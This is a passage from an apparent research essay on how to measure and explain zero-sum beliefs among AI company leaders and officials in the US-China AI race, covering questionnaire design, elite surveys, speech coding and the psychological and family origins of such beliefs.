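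Specific beliefs also tend to predict attitudes on the same subject better than general ones do. Davidai and Tepper cite research in which zero-sum beliefs about race predicted attitudes to discrimination better than general zero-sum beliefs did. In another study they cite, men who perceived discrimination against men came to see relations between the sexes as more zero-sum, but their beliefs about society in general did not change, so a general scale would have missed the shift. Similarly, a minister could become convinced over a few months that China's AI gains are her country's losses without her general score changing.

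A specific scale can be short. *Why are some countries rich and others poor?* describes one with only three items about countries, such as "If some countries get richer, it means that other countries get poorer". Its alpha was between 0.80 and 0.87 in Italy, Britain and South Africa. The economists Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) used similar items in a survey of 20,400 US residents for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*.

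One of Andrews Fearon and Götz's ten items on different areas of life is about innovation, and it nearly fits the AI case: "More innovations by one person or company usually means fewer innovations for others." An AI executive would probably disagree, since laboratories constantly build on each other's methods. But she could still believe that each of her rival's innovations takes customers from her company. The item measures whether people think innovations are limited, but what matters for safety cooperation is who they think benefits from them.

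The specific belief is therefore the one to measure, but the general scale is worth including because people can give the same specific answer for different reasons, and a negotiator would want to know which reason applies to her counterpart. In the interview that UBC Psychology published, Götz explains that he would offer win-win deals to a neighbour who saw only some matters as zero-sum, but would expect a neighbour with a zero-sum mindset to be suspicious of the offer itself.

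### Whose gain and whose loss

A questionnaire also has to allow for asymmetric zero-sum beliefs, which Roberts and Davidai found in seven studies. Many Americans thought the United States loses when China gains, but that China and the rest of the world gain when the United States does. Republicans and Democrats showed the same asymmetry about each other, as did negotiators and colleagues at work. It appeared whether the same people rated both directions or different people rated each.

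The asymmetry disappeared when people judged how other parties relate to one another, so it depends on having a side. It was stronger in people who felt more threatened by a rival country, party or colleague. They were more likely to think that the rival's gains came at their expense, but threat had no effect on their beliefs about what their own gains did to the rival. When the researchers reassured people about their own side's strengths, the asymmetry went away.

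A questionnaire that covers only one direction can therefore mislead. Suppose researchers survey American officials in the week after a Chinese company releases an unexpectedly good model. Agreement with "their gain is our loss" may rise sharply because the officials feel threatened, even if they have no settled view that AI is a zero-sum contest. If the survey had included only "our gain is their loss", it might have shown almost no rise. One-way scales are common. *Towards Gender Harmony Dataset*, which covers 62 countries, includes a six-item gender scale in which every item describes women gaining and men losing. Someone who believes only that men gain at women's expense would score low.

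An asymmetric answer can be accurate, though. If Google improves its models, a small laboratory may lose half its customers, while Google would lose hardly any if the small laboratory improved its own. The small laboratory's chief executive would be right to answer that Google's gains harm her laboratory more than her laboratory's gains harm Google.

Wording can create further asymmetries. *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* (2016) describes experiments on statements that can be worded in four ways, such as "the more for A, the less for B" and "the less for A, the more for B". A strict zero-sum believer should agree equally with all four, but in most cases people preferred some versions to others. For one statement, 87 per cent of the Americans who chose between two versions picked the same one. These preferences arise partly because a resource somebody takes is no longer available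 to others, while a resource somebody gives up may go to anyone. For example, if your best friend spends more time with someone else, you probably see her less, but if she spends less time with that person, she may not spend the freed time with you.

The same applies to computer chips. When a rival laboratory buys more chips, fewer are left, but when it buys fewer, a third laboratory may take the rest. An executive can therefore agree with "when they gain, we lose" and reject "when they lose, we gain" without contradicting herself. To compare the two directions fairly, a questionnaire should describe a gain in both items and change only who gains.

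### Which rival

Even a statement specifically about AI needs to name the rival. Babic and Wong contrast Anthropic's emphasis on AI safety at home with the competitive way its chief executive talks about AI abroad. Public language is weak evidence of private belief, but an executive could consistently see other American laboratories as partners in preventing accidents and any Chinese advance as a defeat. A question about "our competitors in AI" would not separate the American rivals from the Chinese ones.

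The questionnaire also has to specify whether "we" means the respondent's company or her country. An American chief executive would naturally read "we" as her company when the question is about a rival laboratory, and as the United States when it is about China. If Chinese models take customers from her company but cut costs for every other American business, her country may gain even though her company loses.

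Asking about rivals she has no stake in would also help, because Roberts and Davidai's asymmetry appears only when people's own side is involved. If she says that one Chinese laboratory's gains don't hurt another, but that a rival American laboratory's gains hurt hers, her answer probably reflects her own position more than a theory of how the AI industry works.

No published scale appears to measure zero-sum beliefs about competition between AI developers, whether companies or countries. The nearest one measures zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) summarises ten studies in which those beliefs made people more averse to using AI. The two kinds of belief are separate, since someone can think that AI and humanity will prosper together and still think that China and America can't.

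Opinion surveys about the AI race measure other attitudes along with zero-sum belief. In June 2026, 43 per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. People could give that answer because they fear Chinese domination or because they think American leadership would benefit everyone, China included. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey question on whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if it loses some sovereignty. A strong nationalist could say no while believing that cooperation would benefit both sides.

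### Eight items for AI leaders

The eight items below show what a scale for AI leaders might look like. Nobody has tested them. The researcher would replace "the rival" with a name, tell respondents who "we" refers to, and have them rate each item from 1 to 7, once for each rival.

| Item | Their gain, our loss | Our gain, their loss |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | When the rival makes a major advance in AI, we are worse off. | When we make a major advance in AI, the rival is worse off. |
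| Share | The more the rival gains from AI, the less we gain. | The more we gain from AI, the less the rival gains. |
| Safety (reversed) | When the rival's AI becomes safer, we lose nothing. | When our AI becomes safer, the rival loses nothing. |
| Success (reversed) | A success for the rival in AI does not mean a failure for us. | A success for us in AI does not mean a failure for the rival. |

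The researcher subtracts answers to the reversed items from 8, so that a higher number always means a stronger zero-sum belief. The safety items are also worth examining separately, because the belief most likely to stop a leader from sharing safety findings is that a rival's safer model is bad for her company.

Ruth and Omar are two invented chief executives of American AI companies. Ruth answers 7, 6, 3 and 2 to the four items on China's gains and America's losses. Reversing the last two answers gives 7, 6, 5 and 6, an average of 6.0. She answers 2, 2, 7 and 5 to the four items on America's gains and China's losses. Reversing the last two again gives 2, 2, 1 and 3, an average of 2.0. The table gives the rest of her scores, and Omar's.

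| Score, from 1 to 7 | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| General zero-sum mindset | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| China's gain, America's loss | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| America's gain, China's loss | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Average for China | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rival American laboratory's gain, own company's loss | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Own company's gain, rival American laboratory's loss | 1.5 | 5.0 |

On the general scale, Omar appears more zero-sum than Ruth, which is a fair guide to how they see other American laboratories. Their averages on China are identical, but Ruth's combines a belief that China's gains hurt America badly with a belief that America's gains do China little harm. If beliefs guide choices, she should be more reluctant than Omar to accept a deal that gives China something, although a researcher with only the general scale would predict the reverse.

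Testing the items on the leaders themselves would be difficult because the leading AI companies have so few chief executives. Checking whether a questionnaire measures one belief or two requires factor analysis, a statistical technique for which Andrews Fearon and Götz cite about 200 people as the minimum. Researchers would have to develop the scale with a larger group that knows the industry, such as laboratory employees and government officials, and then assume that the items mean the same thing to the leaders.

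### How the measurement can fail

Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose one of them answers 6 to every item. He scores 6.0 on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale, which has no reversed items, and looks like a firm believer. He scores 4.9 on the seven-item mindset scale, which has two reversed items, and 4.0 on the eight AI items, half of which are reversed. Reversing half the items keeps him from being mistaken for a firm believer, but he now looks like a moderate. Omar's 4.0 for China might likewise reflect a balanced view or a habit of agreeing, and only his answers to the individual items would show which.

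Reversed items must only deny the zero-sum claim. Disagreement with a positive statement, such as "cooperation on AI helps both sides", should not count as zero-sum belief, because Andrews Fearon and Götz found that answers to positive statements formed a separate cluster. This can happen because the same person can agree with both kinds of statement. In YouGov's *Zero-Sum Thinking* (2025), a poll of 1,134 American adults, 33 per cent agreed that some people's successes are usually other people's failures, and 80 per cent agreed that a person who does much for the good of others profits as well. These figures add up to 113 per cent, so at least 13 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of different situations, as a minister might if she wanted to cooperate with China on preventing accidents and beat it on everything else.

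Items can also measure distrust or dislike. "China would break any agreement on AI" would measure distrust. One of Andrews Fearon and Götz's items about rival groups is about whether the groups' "values and goals" are incompatible. An American official might agree because China is not a democracy, but still see large gains from trade with it. To separate zero-sum belief from distrust, researchers can ask whether "we" would benefit from a particular safety agreement if the rival kept every promise, since a leader who only distrusts the rival can say yes.

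Other questions measure beliefs about who is ahead in the race. In the Pew survey, Americans were three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older survey by the AI governance research group GovAI, found that only a minority of Americans thought either country's AI research was the best in the world. Someone can believe that China is ahead without believing that its lead harms the United States.

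A harder problem is that agreeing with an item doesn't show whether a leader exaggerates the conflict, judges it correctly or just hates being behind. Asking for a number partly solves this. A researcher could ask a leader how much revenue her company would gain or lose if the rival earned an extra $100 million from AI. If she says it would lose $50 million, and the best available estimate is $10 million, she overstates the loss by 40 cents for every dollar the rival gains. In the stag hunt worked out earlier, that corresponds to a w of 0.4, well above the 0.25 at which restraint becomes impossible. The method works only where somebody can estimate the true loss, which is feasible for revenue but much harder for national security.

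Comparisons between countries are the least reliable. In Różycka-Tran and colleagues' data, American students averaged 3.30 on the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale and Chinese students 4.07. This difference is weak evidence that China's leaders see AI in more zero-sum terms than America's do, because only about 8 per cent of the variation in the belief was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American student would score higher than a randomly chosen Chinese one about 30 per cent of the time. Students in Taiwan scored higher than either group, at 4.34, so a high average is poor evidence of rivalry with the United States.

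Part of the difference between countries may not reflect zero-sum belief. For each of the eight statements, Różycka-Tran and colleagues estimated how much of the variation between countries came from something other than the belief the scale is meant to measure. The figure was 91 per cent for the statement that people's interests are inconsistent in most situations, and 7 per cent for the statement that people get richer when others get poorer. They checked whether national income, individualism, human development or democracy explained these distortions, and none did.

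Translation may affect scores. In Andrews Fearon and Götz's scale, the tennis game became a football match in French and a cricket match in Urdu, both of which can end in a draw, while a tennis match can't. Small changes in English wording can matter too. When the researchers replaced "person" with "group", Americans' scores rose slightly but reliably, while scores in India and Italy showed no clear change. An AI questionnaire would need similar checks in English and Mandarin before anyone used it to compare American and Chinese officials. Comparing how one official sees two rivals is safer, because her language and answering habits are the same for both.

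## Infer the beliefs of leaders from surveys, speeches and records

Leaders seldom fill in questionnaires. *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2020) explains that politicians are few and busy, and that gatekeepers often keep researchers away from them. In the studies it reviewed, response rates ranged from 10 per cent, in some mail and online surveys of American legislators, to 90 per cent, in a few studies of members of parliament. Face-to-face interviews usually get higher response rates than online surveys. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021), written by researchers who have run such studies, adds that elites take part more readily if they are sure of anonymity.

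Researchers can't honestly promise anonymity to the heads of AI companies. If a survey of six chief executives reports that one of them sees every rival's gain as a loss, people in the industry will guess who it is. Refusals also matter more in a group this small. Fifty answers from 500 legislators can still represent the whole legislature, but if four of the six chief executives refuse, the researcher has only two responses and doesn't know how the other four differ. An assistant may also have filled in the survey for an executive who did respond.

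Researchers therefore survey people close to the decision-makers instead, or study what the leaders themselves have said, written and done.

### Surveys of people near the top

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) tested many commentators' claim that Washington is now united in seeing China as a threat. They surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and about 1,270 foreign-policy experts in December 2022. The experts were 789 academics, 231 think-tank researchers and 255 policymakers. The policymakers had worked on national security, trade or development, at the level of assistant director or above, under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term.

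Respondents rated from 0 to 6 how much China's Belt and Road Initiative, a global programme of ports, railways and other infrastructure, threatens the US national interest. Policymakers' average rating was between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than those of the other three groups. Republican policymakers rated the threat 1.05 points higher than Democratic policymakers did, whereas the gap between the parties was only 0.28 points among the public. East Asia specialists saw less of a threat than other experts, and security specialists saw more. Using a public poll to estimate what policymakers think of China would therefore give the wrong average and miss most of the disagreement between the parties.

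Lin and Ralston also ran an experiment that bears more directly on zero-sum beliefs. All participants read that China's foreign minister had called worries about the initiative overstated, and some also read one of three reasons why. One reason, that the initiative is "a non-zero-sum enterprise that generates benefits for all", lowered the perceived threat by about half a point among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts. A promise to waive and restructure African countries' debts had a similar effect on think-tank researchers. None of the reasons reassured the policymakers as a group, and an appeal to fairness made them feel about 0.23 points more threatened.

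The experiment included too few policymakers to show that they hold firmer zero-sum beliefs than other experts. If Lin and Ralston divided them evenly, about 64 read each version. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two groups of that size would differ by 0.23 points or more almost 40 per cent of the time by chance, and the experiment would miss a real effect of half a point about half the time.

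The ratings also measure threat, which is different from zero-sum belief. The survey took place a month after ChatGPT launched, so it can't show what officials have come to think about AI since.

### Whether leaders respond like everyone else

We can learn about ministers from experiments on students and paid volunteers only to the extent that ministers respond to the same things in the same way. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested this by collecting 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. After correcting for the number of tests, he found that the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12 per cent).

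Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the experiments had little effect on either group, which weakens this support for applying lay studies to leaders. They set aside 23 comparisons that they considered non-political or not real tests. Of the remaining 139 treatments, only 28 significantly changed the public's answers and only 30 changed the elites'. If neither group reacts to a treatment, the two will look alike, even if they would react differently to a stronger one. The two groups differed in 43 per cent of the cases where the treatment affected the public and in 63 per cent of those where it affected elites.

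Those two percentages are probably too high. Some significant results are flukes, and a fluke in one group will usually look like a difference between the groups. Many elite samples were also small, with more than 50 people in only about half of the comparisons. The true rate could be well above Kertzer's 12 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

Among people who had received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz also found a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and the public. Questions that one group rates highly tend to get high ratings from the other. But a correlation ignores any constant difference, so it would be just as high if elites rated every foreign threat a full point higher than the public did, as Lin and Ralston's policymakers rated the Belt and Road Initiative.

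If an experiment shows that zero-sum beliefs make students less cooperative, we can reasonably expect an effect in the same direction among ministers, but not necessarily of the same size. The evidence is even weaker for chief executives, because Kertzer's definition of elites covers people in politics and government but not in business.

### Scoring how a leader describes the world

Dyson and Parent (2017) point out in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* that foreign leaders don't answer questions about their beliefs under oath, but they do talk a great deal in public. Operational code analysis uses these public statements to estimate whether a leader sees the political world as friendly or hostile. It began after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to understand how the Bolsheviks negotiated and Nathan Leites studied their writings. Later researchers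 turned it into a system for scoring verbs.

The coder looks for statements in which somebody acts towards somebody else, notes whether the actor is on the speaker's side ("self") or not ("other"), and scores the verb. Rewarding scores +3, promising benefits +2, supporting +1, opposing −1, threatening −2 and punishing −3. For example, Dyson and Parent code Vladimir Putin's remark "We are using force against the bandits" as self, −3.

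The coder calculates a leader's image of others by subtracting the share of "other" statements that are negative from the share that are positive. The score ranges from −1, if the leader portrays others as wholly hostile, to +1, if wholly friendly. If a minister makes 50 statements about the actions of foreign governments, and 30 describe friendly actions and 20 describe hostile ones, her score is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The same calculation on "self" statements estimates whether she prefers cooperation or conflict as a strategy.

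Dyson and Parent used a computer to score more than a million words that Putin spoke on foreign policy between becoming acting president and the end of 2016. His score for "image of others", where higher means friendlier, was 0.48, exactly the average for eleven leaders of mainstream powers and well above the 0.15 average for five leaders of rogue states. Yet he annexed Crimea in 2014 and ordered the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. His speeches may have disguised his beliefs, or his general worldview may have had little to do with his plans for one neighbour. Dyson and Parent also found that he was far more hostile when he talked about terrorism, which the overall average doesn't show. For AI, it would be safer to score only the passages about AI, and to score what a leader says about each rival separately.

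Researchers have applied the method to Xi Jinping and Trump, the two leaders who matter most for an AI agreement. *Prospect Theory, Operational Code Analysis, and Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Feng and He) examines Xi's conduct in two crises in 2014, and *Profiling the President* (White) examines Trump. Their scores would be only a starting point, because a leader can be hostile without holding zero-sum beliefs, or hold them without being hostile. A president who considers China hostile may still think that an AI accident would hurt both countries, while a chess player can speak warmly of an opponent whose every gain is her loss. To find zero-sum beliefs, a coder has to look for claims about who gains and who loses.

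### Counting race talk

Another approach is to count how often people describe AI as a contest. An early example is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covered 7.9 million articles from American news sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It counted a "Competition" frame when AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry". This frame appeared 1,702 times, more than twice as often as any of the other three frames studied, which were about killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. More than 95 per cent of the articles on AI contained none of the four.

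PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, used the Competition frame most, with 380 occurrences. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for 509, or 30 per cent. A large part of the race talk in the sample was therefore publicity, which companies may have written to impress customers and investors.

A word search also doesn't distinguish writers who accept the idea of a race from those who reject it. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, argues that "framing AI as a zero-sum competition" ignores how much AI development depends on supply chains, talent and research that cross borders. "AI" and "competition" are 15 characters apart in that phrase, so a search like CSET's would count Xiao's criticism of the frame as a use of it.

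Language models can do better, because they consider the rest of the passage. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) describes a method in which a model lists the politicians and parties that a speaker mentions, then judges the speaker's attitude to each. The results were significantly better when the model read speeches in the original language, even Hungarian, than in machine translation. Researchers could adapt the method to score how a minister talks about each AI rival, and should give the model Chinese statements in Chinese.

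Researchers who use a language model to code leaders' speeches would still have to check its work. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, warned that there was little evidence on whether language models follow political scientists' coding instructions faithfully. The models they tested had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to the much larger models of late 2026. The obvious check is to have people code a sample of the same speeches and see how often the model agrees with them, though this assumes the people agree with one another.

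### Two coders and three statements

Suppose two coders score each statement 0 if it doesn't present AI as a contest, 1 if it presents a contest without indicating what happens to the losers, and 2 if it presents one side's gain as the other's loss. They also note whether it mentions a shared interest. The table shows how they might code three official statements.

| Statement | First coder | Second coder | Shared interest? |
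|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the US AI Action Plan, July 2025: "Winning the AI Race" | 1 | 2 | Both say no |
| Donald Trump, September 2026: the nation that leads on AI "wins" | 1 | 2 | Both say no |
| Chinese foreign ministry, September 2026: "vicious competition" disrupts AI governance, which "serves no one's interest" | 0 | 1 | Both say yes |

The US government published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott criticizes the idea of an AI race for treating innovation as a zero-sum game. The second coder agrees that the idea is zero-sum, because a race has one winner. The first coder replies that the title doesn't indicate what happens to the runner-up. A country that came second in AI might still be much richer than it is today. The coders could also disagree about whether to code titles, since people choose them to attract attention.

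ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins". The second coder thinks that a winner implies a loser, but the first wants to know what the other nations would lose. On 14 September Trump also wrote, "We are leading China, and all others." That sentence is about rank, and a person can be proud of leading without believing that it makes the followers worse off.

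Operational code analysis doesn't settle the matter. Leading someone is neither a reward nor a punishment, so a strict coder would leave Trump's sentence out. A coder who took it as opposition to China would score it −1, and software that wrongly parsed "leading" as "guiding" might score it +1. One such choice hardly affects the result for a sample of thousands of sentences, but when the sample is a single sentence, it determines whether Trump appears wholly hostile or wholly cooperative.

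The same day, the Chinese foreign ministry responded to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by blaming "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for disrupting global AI governance. The first coder gives the reply a 0 because, if disruption serves nobody, everyone loses, which is the opposite of a zero-sum claim. The second gives it a 1 because accusing someone of competing viciously implies that the ministry thought a contest was under way. An operational coder would also have trouble, because the sentence names no actor. The coder could score it only by deciding that the ministry meant the United States, in which case the disruption would count as a hostile act by another country and score −3.

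The coders disagree about all three statements on the main scale, but agree each time about shared interests. If they followed a stricter rule and gave a 2 only when a statement specifies what the other side loses, both would give the two American statements a 1. But they would then miss speakers who don't mention the loss because they think it's obvious.

Researchers should also report how much of the agreement between coders could be due to chance. Suppose two coders label 100 statements as zero-sum or not zero-sum, and agree on 80. If each labels 70 of them zero-sum, they would agree on about 58 by chance, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.52, which means the coders achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

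### Telling belief from tactics

Even if coders agreed on how to classify every statement, they would only know what leaders say. Leaders can use race talk to attract government money, fend off regulation or win votes without believing it. Trump, for example, has resisted calls for stronger AI regulation on the grounds that it could let China overtake America. The claim that the leading nation "wins" supports his case whether or not he believes it. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of the Competition frame, acknowledges that opinion makers use language to justify new investments and policies, but still treats the framing of AI as a barometer of elite opinion. A frame becomes a less reliable barometer the more deliberately people use it to persuade.

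Politicians may also misjudge what their audience wants to hear. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public, and found that elites think the public is more isolationist than it is. A senator who makes this mistake might not publicly support an AI agreement that both she and her voters would welcome.

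Cooperative talk can be just as tactical. Lin and Ralston note that Chinese officials often describe their country's economic initiatives as "non-zero-sum". American export controls bar China from buying the most advanced AI chips, which gives its government an obvious reason to condemn confrontation. The foreign ministry's reply is therefore weak evidence that China's leaders see a large shared interest in AI.

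Such evidence is weaker the more often people without the belief would say the same thing. Suppose half of American politicians hold a zero-sum belief about China and AI. Suppose also that 90 per cent of those who hold it call AI a race that America must win, as do 70 per cent of those who don't. If a politician says this, the chance that he holds the belief rises only from 50 to 56 per cent. Hearing him repeat it adds almost nothing, because he has the same reasons to say it every time.

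One statement against a politician's interest can be better evidence of his beliefs than a dozen rousing speeches. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a politician holds the zero-sum belief. Suppose also that 5 per cent of politicians who hold it, and 25 per cent of those who don't, would tell a hawkish audience that Americans also benefit from China's progress in AI. If he says this, the chance that he holds the belief falls to 17 per cent.

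Different views are awkward to express in different countries. Xiao argues that the race narrative makes it politically difficult to pursue cooperation without appearing to concede an advantage. An American official who publicly proposes cooperation with China therefore takes a risk. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that September that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI. He took much less risk, because his own government was presenting itself as the champion of cooperation.

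Private records help because leaders aren't addressing the public in them. Saddam Hussein taped many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. His view of the world was about as hostile on the tapes as in his speeches, although he described the United States as more hostile in public. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is private email released in court cases, such as the messages between OpenAI's founders that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. But a founder who writes that a rival must not build advanced AI first may be trying to recruit a colleague or persuade a backer, and the lawyers on each side pick out the messages that help their case.

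Choices that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than statements. Katagiri and Min studied more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 and found that the White House's view of the Soviet Union changed more in response to Soviet actions than to public or private Soviet statements. This shows which evidence officials found convincing, but not that they interpreted it correctly.

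Researchers can also estimate the strength of a belief from a costly choice. Suppose a chip company turns down $1 billion in profit from sales to China, and its chief executive thinks the chips would have been worth $5 billion to the buyers. If her only reason was to deny them that gain, she must count each dollar they gain as a loss of at least 20 cents. Like a questionnaire answer, this figure doesn't show whether her belief is correct. The estimate also depends on the decision-maker bearing the loss. When a president blocks the same sale, most of the loss falls on the company and its shareholders, so his decision reveals less about how much he would give up to hold China back.

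The most useful evidence would be a decision that left the leader's company worse off, together with a private record of the reasons for it. Suppose a chief executive refuses a joint safety test that would have cut her company's costs. If she wrote to her board that the rival would leak the results, she distrusts the rival. But she probably holds the zero-sum belief if her reason was that anything that makes the rival's model safer is bad for her company.

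## Find out what produces the belief

If a chief executive thinks that anything good for her rival is bad for her company, anyone who hopes to change her mind needs to know where she got the idea. If she formed it during a shortage of computer chips, it may fade once chips are plentiful. If she grew up with it, a few months of good news about the industry probably won't change it. She may also have worked it out correctly from her company's accounts, in which case a negotiator should try to change her incentives rather than her psychology.

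Nobody has studied what causes zero-sum beliefs among the leaders of AI companies, so any conclusion about the causes is an inference from research on people in very different circumstances.

### Scarcity and threat

People tend to see a contest as zero-sum when resources are scarce. Davidai and Tepper review experiments in which gloomy economic forecasts strengthened zero-sum beliefs. People also became more inclined to believe that one person succeeds at another's expense when researchers prompted them to compare themselves with somebody more successful financially. The comparison didn't make them poorer, so a rich person might react the same way to somebody richer.

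People can also believe in a shortage that doesn't exist. Many assume that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, a mistake economists call the lump of labour fallacy. Anyone who assumes this will conclude that every immigrant who gets a job takes it from a citizen, but immigrants also create jobs by spending money and starting businesses.

Feeling threatened also makes people's beliefs more zero-sum. Negotiators who expect a competitive counterpart see the talks as more zero-sum than those who expect a friendly one. In other experiments, people who worked under an assertive leader came to see success as more zero-sum than those who worked under an approachable one. Threat also strengthened the asymmetric beliefs that Roberts and Davidai studied.

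Davidai and Tepper suspect that scarcity and threat are especially powerful together. For example, somebody who thinks mainly about what she could lose feels threatened and notices what might run short. This is still a hypothesis, because most experiments have changed only one cause at a time.

### Win-win denial

Economists usually assume that a voluntary trade leaves both sides better off, since either could have refused it. *Win–Win Denial* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2021) found that many people disagree. Participants read about ordinary purchases and judged whether the buyer and the seller ended up better or worse off.

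| Purchase | Both gain | Seller gains, buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Haircut, $15 | 60.5% | 19.8% |
| Shirt, $30 | 53.5% | 38.4% |
| Car, $33,000 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Chocolate bar, $2 | 46.5% | 27.9% |
| Olive oil, $8 | 46.5% | 34.9% |

Both sides gained in only about half the answers, and the seller gained at the buyer's expense in about a third. For the car, the average benefit rating was −0.02 for the buyer and 3.09 for the dealer.

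One explanation is that people treat money as worth more than the things it buys, so whoever ends up with the money seems to have won. Another is that they don't ask why the buyer made the purchase. Davidai and Tepper report that people give fewer zero-sum answers when prompted to consider that buyers and sellers have different priorities. They also use the research on trades to question the theory that zero-sum beliefs are just a leftover from prehistoric scarcity. Our distant ancestors bartered and had no money, yet people are less likely to see a loser in a barter than in a purchase.

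If a lack of thought is part of the cause, people who think harder about a deal should see it as less zero-sum, and some evidence suggests they do. People with training in economics are much less likely to see trade or immigration as zero-sum, although people who already saw the benefits of trade may have been more likely to study economics. Negotiators see less conflict when they have to explain their beliefs. They also see less conflict in talks among several parties than in talks between two, perhaps because they have to work out what each party wants. This difference is a psychological reason to expect more trouble between the United States and China than among half a dozen AI companies, in addition to the reason given by Snidal's arithmetic of relative gains.

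### Beliefs that suit the believer

A person can also reason her way to a zero-sum belief because it supports what she already wants. Davidai and Ongis propose that American conservatives see zero-sum conflict when someone challenges the status quo, while liberals see it when someone defends the status quo.

In one of their experiments, 296 Americans rated statements about race. Half read statements claiming, for example, that the easier it is for Black students to get into college, the harder it is for white students. The other half read the same kind of statement with the groups reversed. Both versions are true if the number of places is fixed, and both may be false if it can grow. But the more conservative people were, the more they agreed with the first version (a correlation of 0.35) and the less they agreed with the second (−0.33). An experiment with 197 people on wages and profits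 gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.44 for the claim that higher wages hurt profits and −0.17 for the claim that higher profits hurt wages, though the −0.17 could be due to chance.

Davidai and Ongis think such beliefs help people feel sure of their position and win others over to it. They acknowledge that their studies can't separate people who sincerely hold the belief from people who merely find it a useful argument. They could randomly assign the wording but not people's politics, so the experiments show that the wording changes who agrees, but the motive remains an interpretation. About 43 per cent of conservatives and 26 per cent of liberals didn't fit the pattern.

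### Family history

Some people may have inherited the belief. Chinoy and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023, asking about their families as well as their opinions. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 four zero-sum statements, in which one side generally gets richer at the other's expense. The statements were about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade with each other, and income classes.

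People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. The economists used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the four answers that captured the most variation in them, which was more than half. They rescaled this average into a score from 0 to 1. The mean score was 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

People with higher scores were more in favour of income redistribution, affirmative action and immigration restrictions. Democrats scored slightly higher than Republicans, but both parties had many people at each end of the scale. The quarter of Democrats with the most zero-sum views were more likely than the rest to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Zero-sum talk about China may therefore win votes from both parties.

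Survey respondents reported how their parents and grandparents had lived and what their grandparents' childhood homes had been like, which gave some information about four generations. The table shows how the score differed with family history among people of similar age, sex, education and party.

| Family history | Difference in zero-sum score |
|---|---|
| Each step up in relative income from parents to respondent | −0.022 |
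| Respondent immigrated to the US | −0.044 |
| A parent immigrated | −0.030 |
| A grandparent immigrated | −0.003 (could be chance) |
| Black respondent, compared with white | +0.048 |
| Enslaved ancestor, among Black respondents | +0.020 |
| Enslaved ancestor, among white respondents | +0.144 |

The income steps run from "far below average" to "far above average", so someone who climbed from the bottom to the top would score about 0.09 lower than someone who stayed put. The link was about as strong for climbs made by earlier generations. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that families that have risen have seen firsthand that people can get ahead. Surprisingly, falling made no clear difference. People with zero-sum views might remember their family's past as bleaker than it was, but the link also appeared when the economists measured mobility by occupation, which is harder to misremember.

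Immigrants may have learned from experience that they could do well without making their neighbours poorer, or people who already thought so may have been readier to emigrate. Respondents whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 scored a little lower on zero-sum thinking, even if none of their own ancestors had immigrated recently, which is a small clue that experience matters.

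Slavery is zero-sum, or worse, because the enslaver takes what the enslaved person loses. So it makes sense that people whose families suffered it would see the world that way. But the figures for enslaved ancestors are hard to interpret. Among Black respondents, 44 per cent didn't know whether they had any, and the main analysis counted them as having none. Respondents could also decide what counted as enslavement, and some included indentured servitude or imprisonment in war. About 6 per cent of white respondents reported an enslaved ancestor, and people who already saw history as a story of exploitation may have been more likely to report one.

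Census records avoid that problem. People who grew up in counties where more of the population was enslaved in 1860 scored higher, whether or not they reported enslaved ancestors. Scores differed by about 0.02 between a county with no slavery and one where half the people were enslaved. Outside the South, scores were also higher in counties that had received more white Southern migrants, which suggests that people can bring the belief with them when they move.

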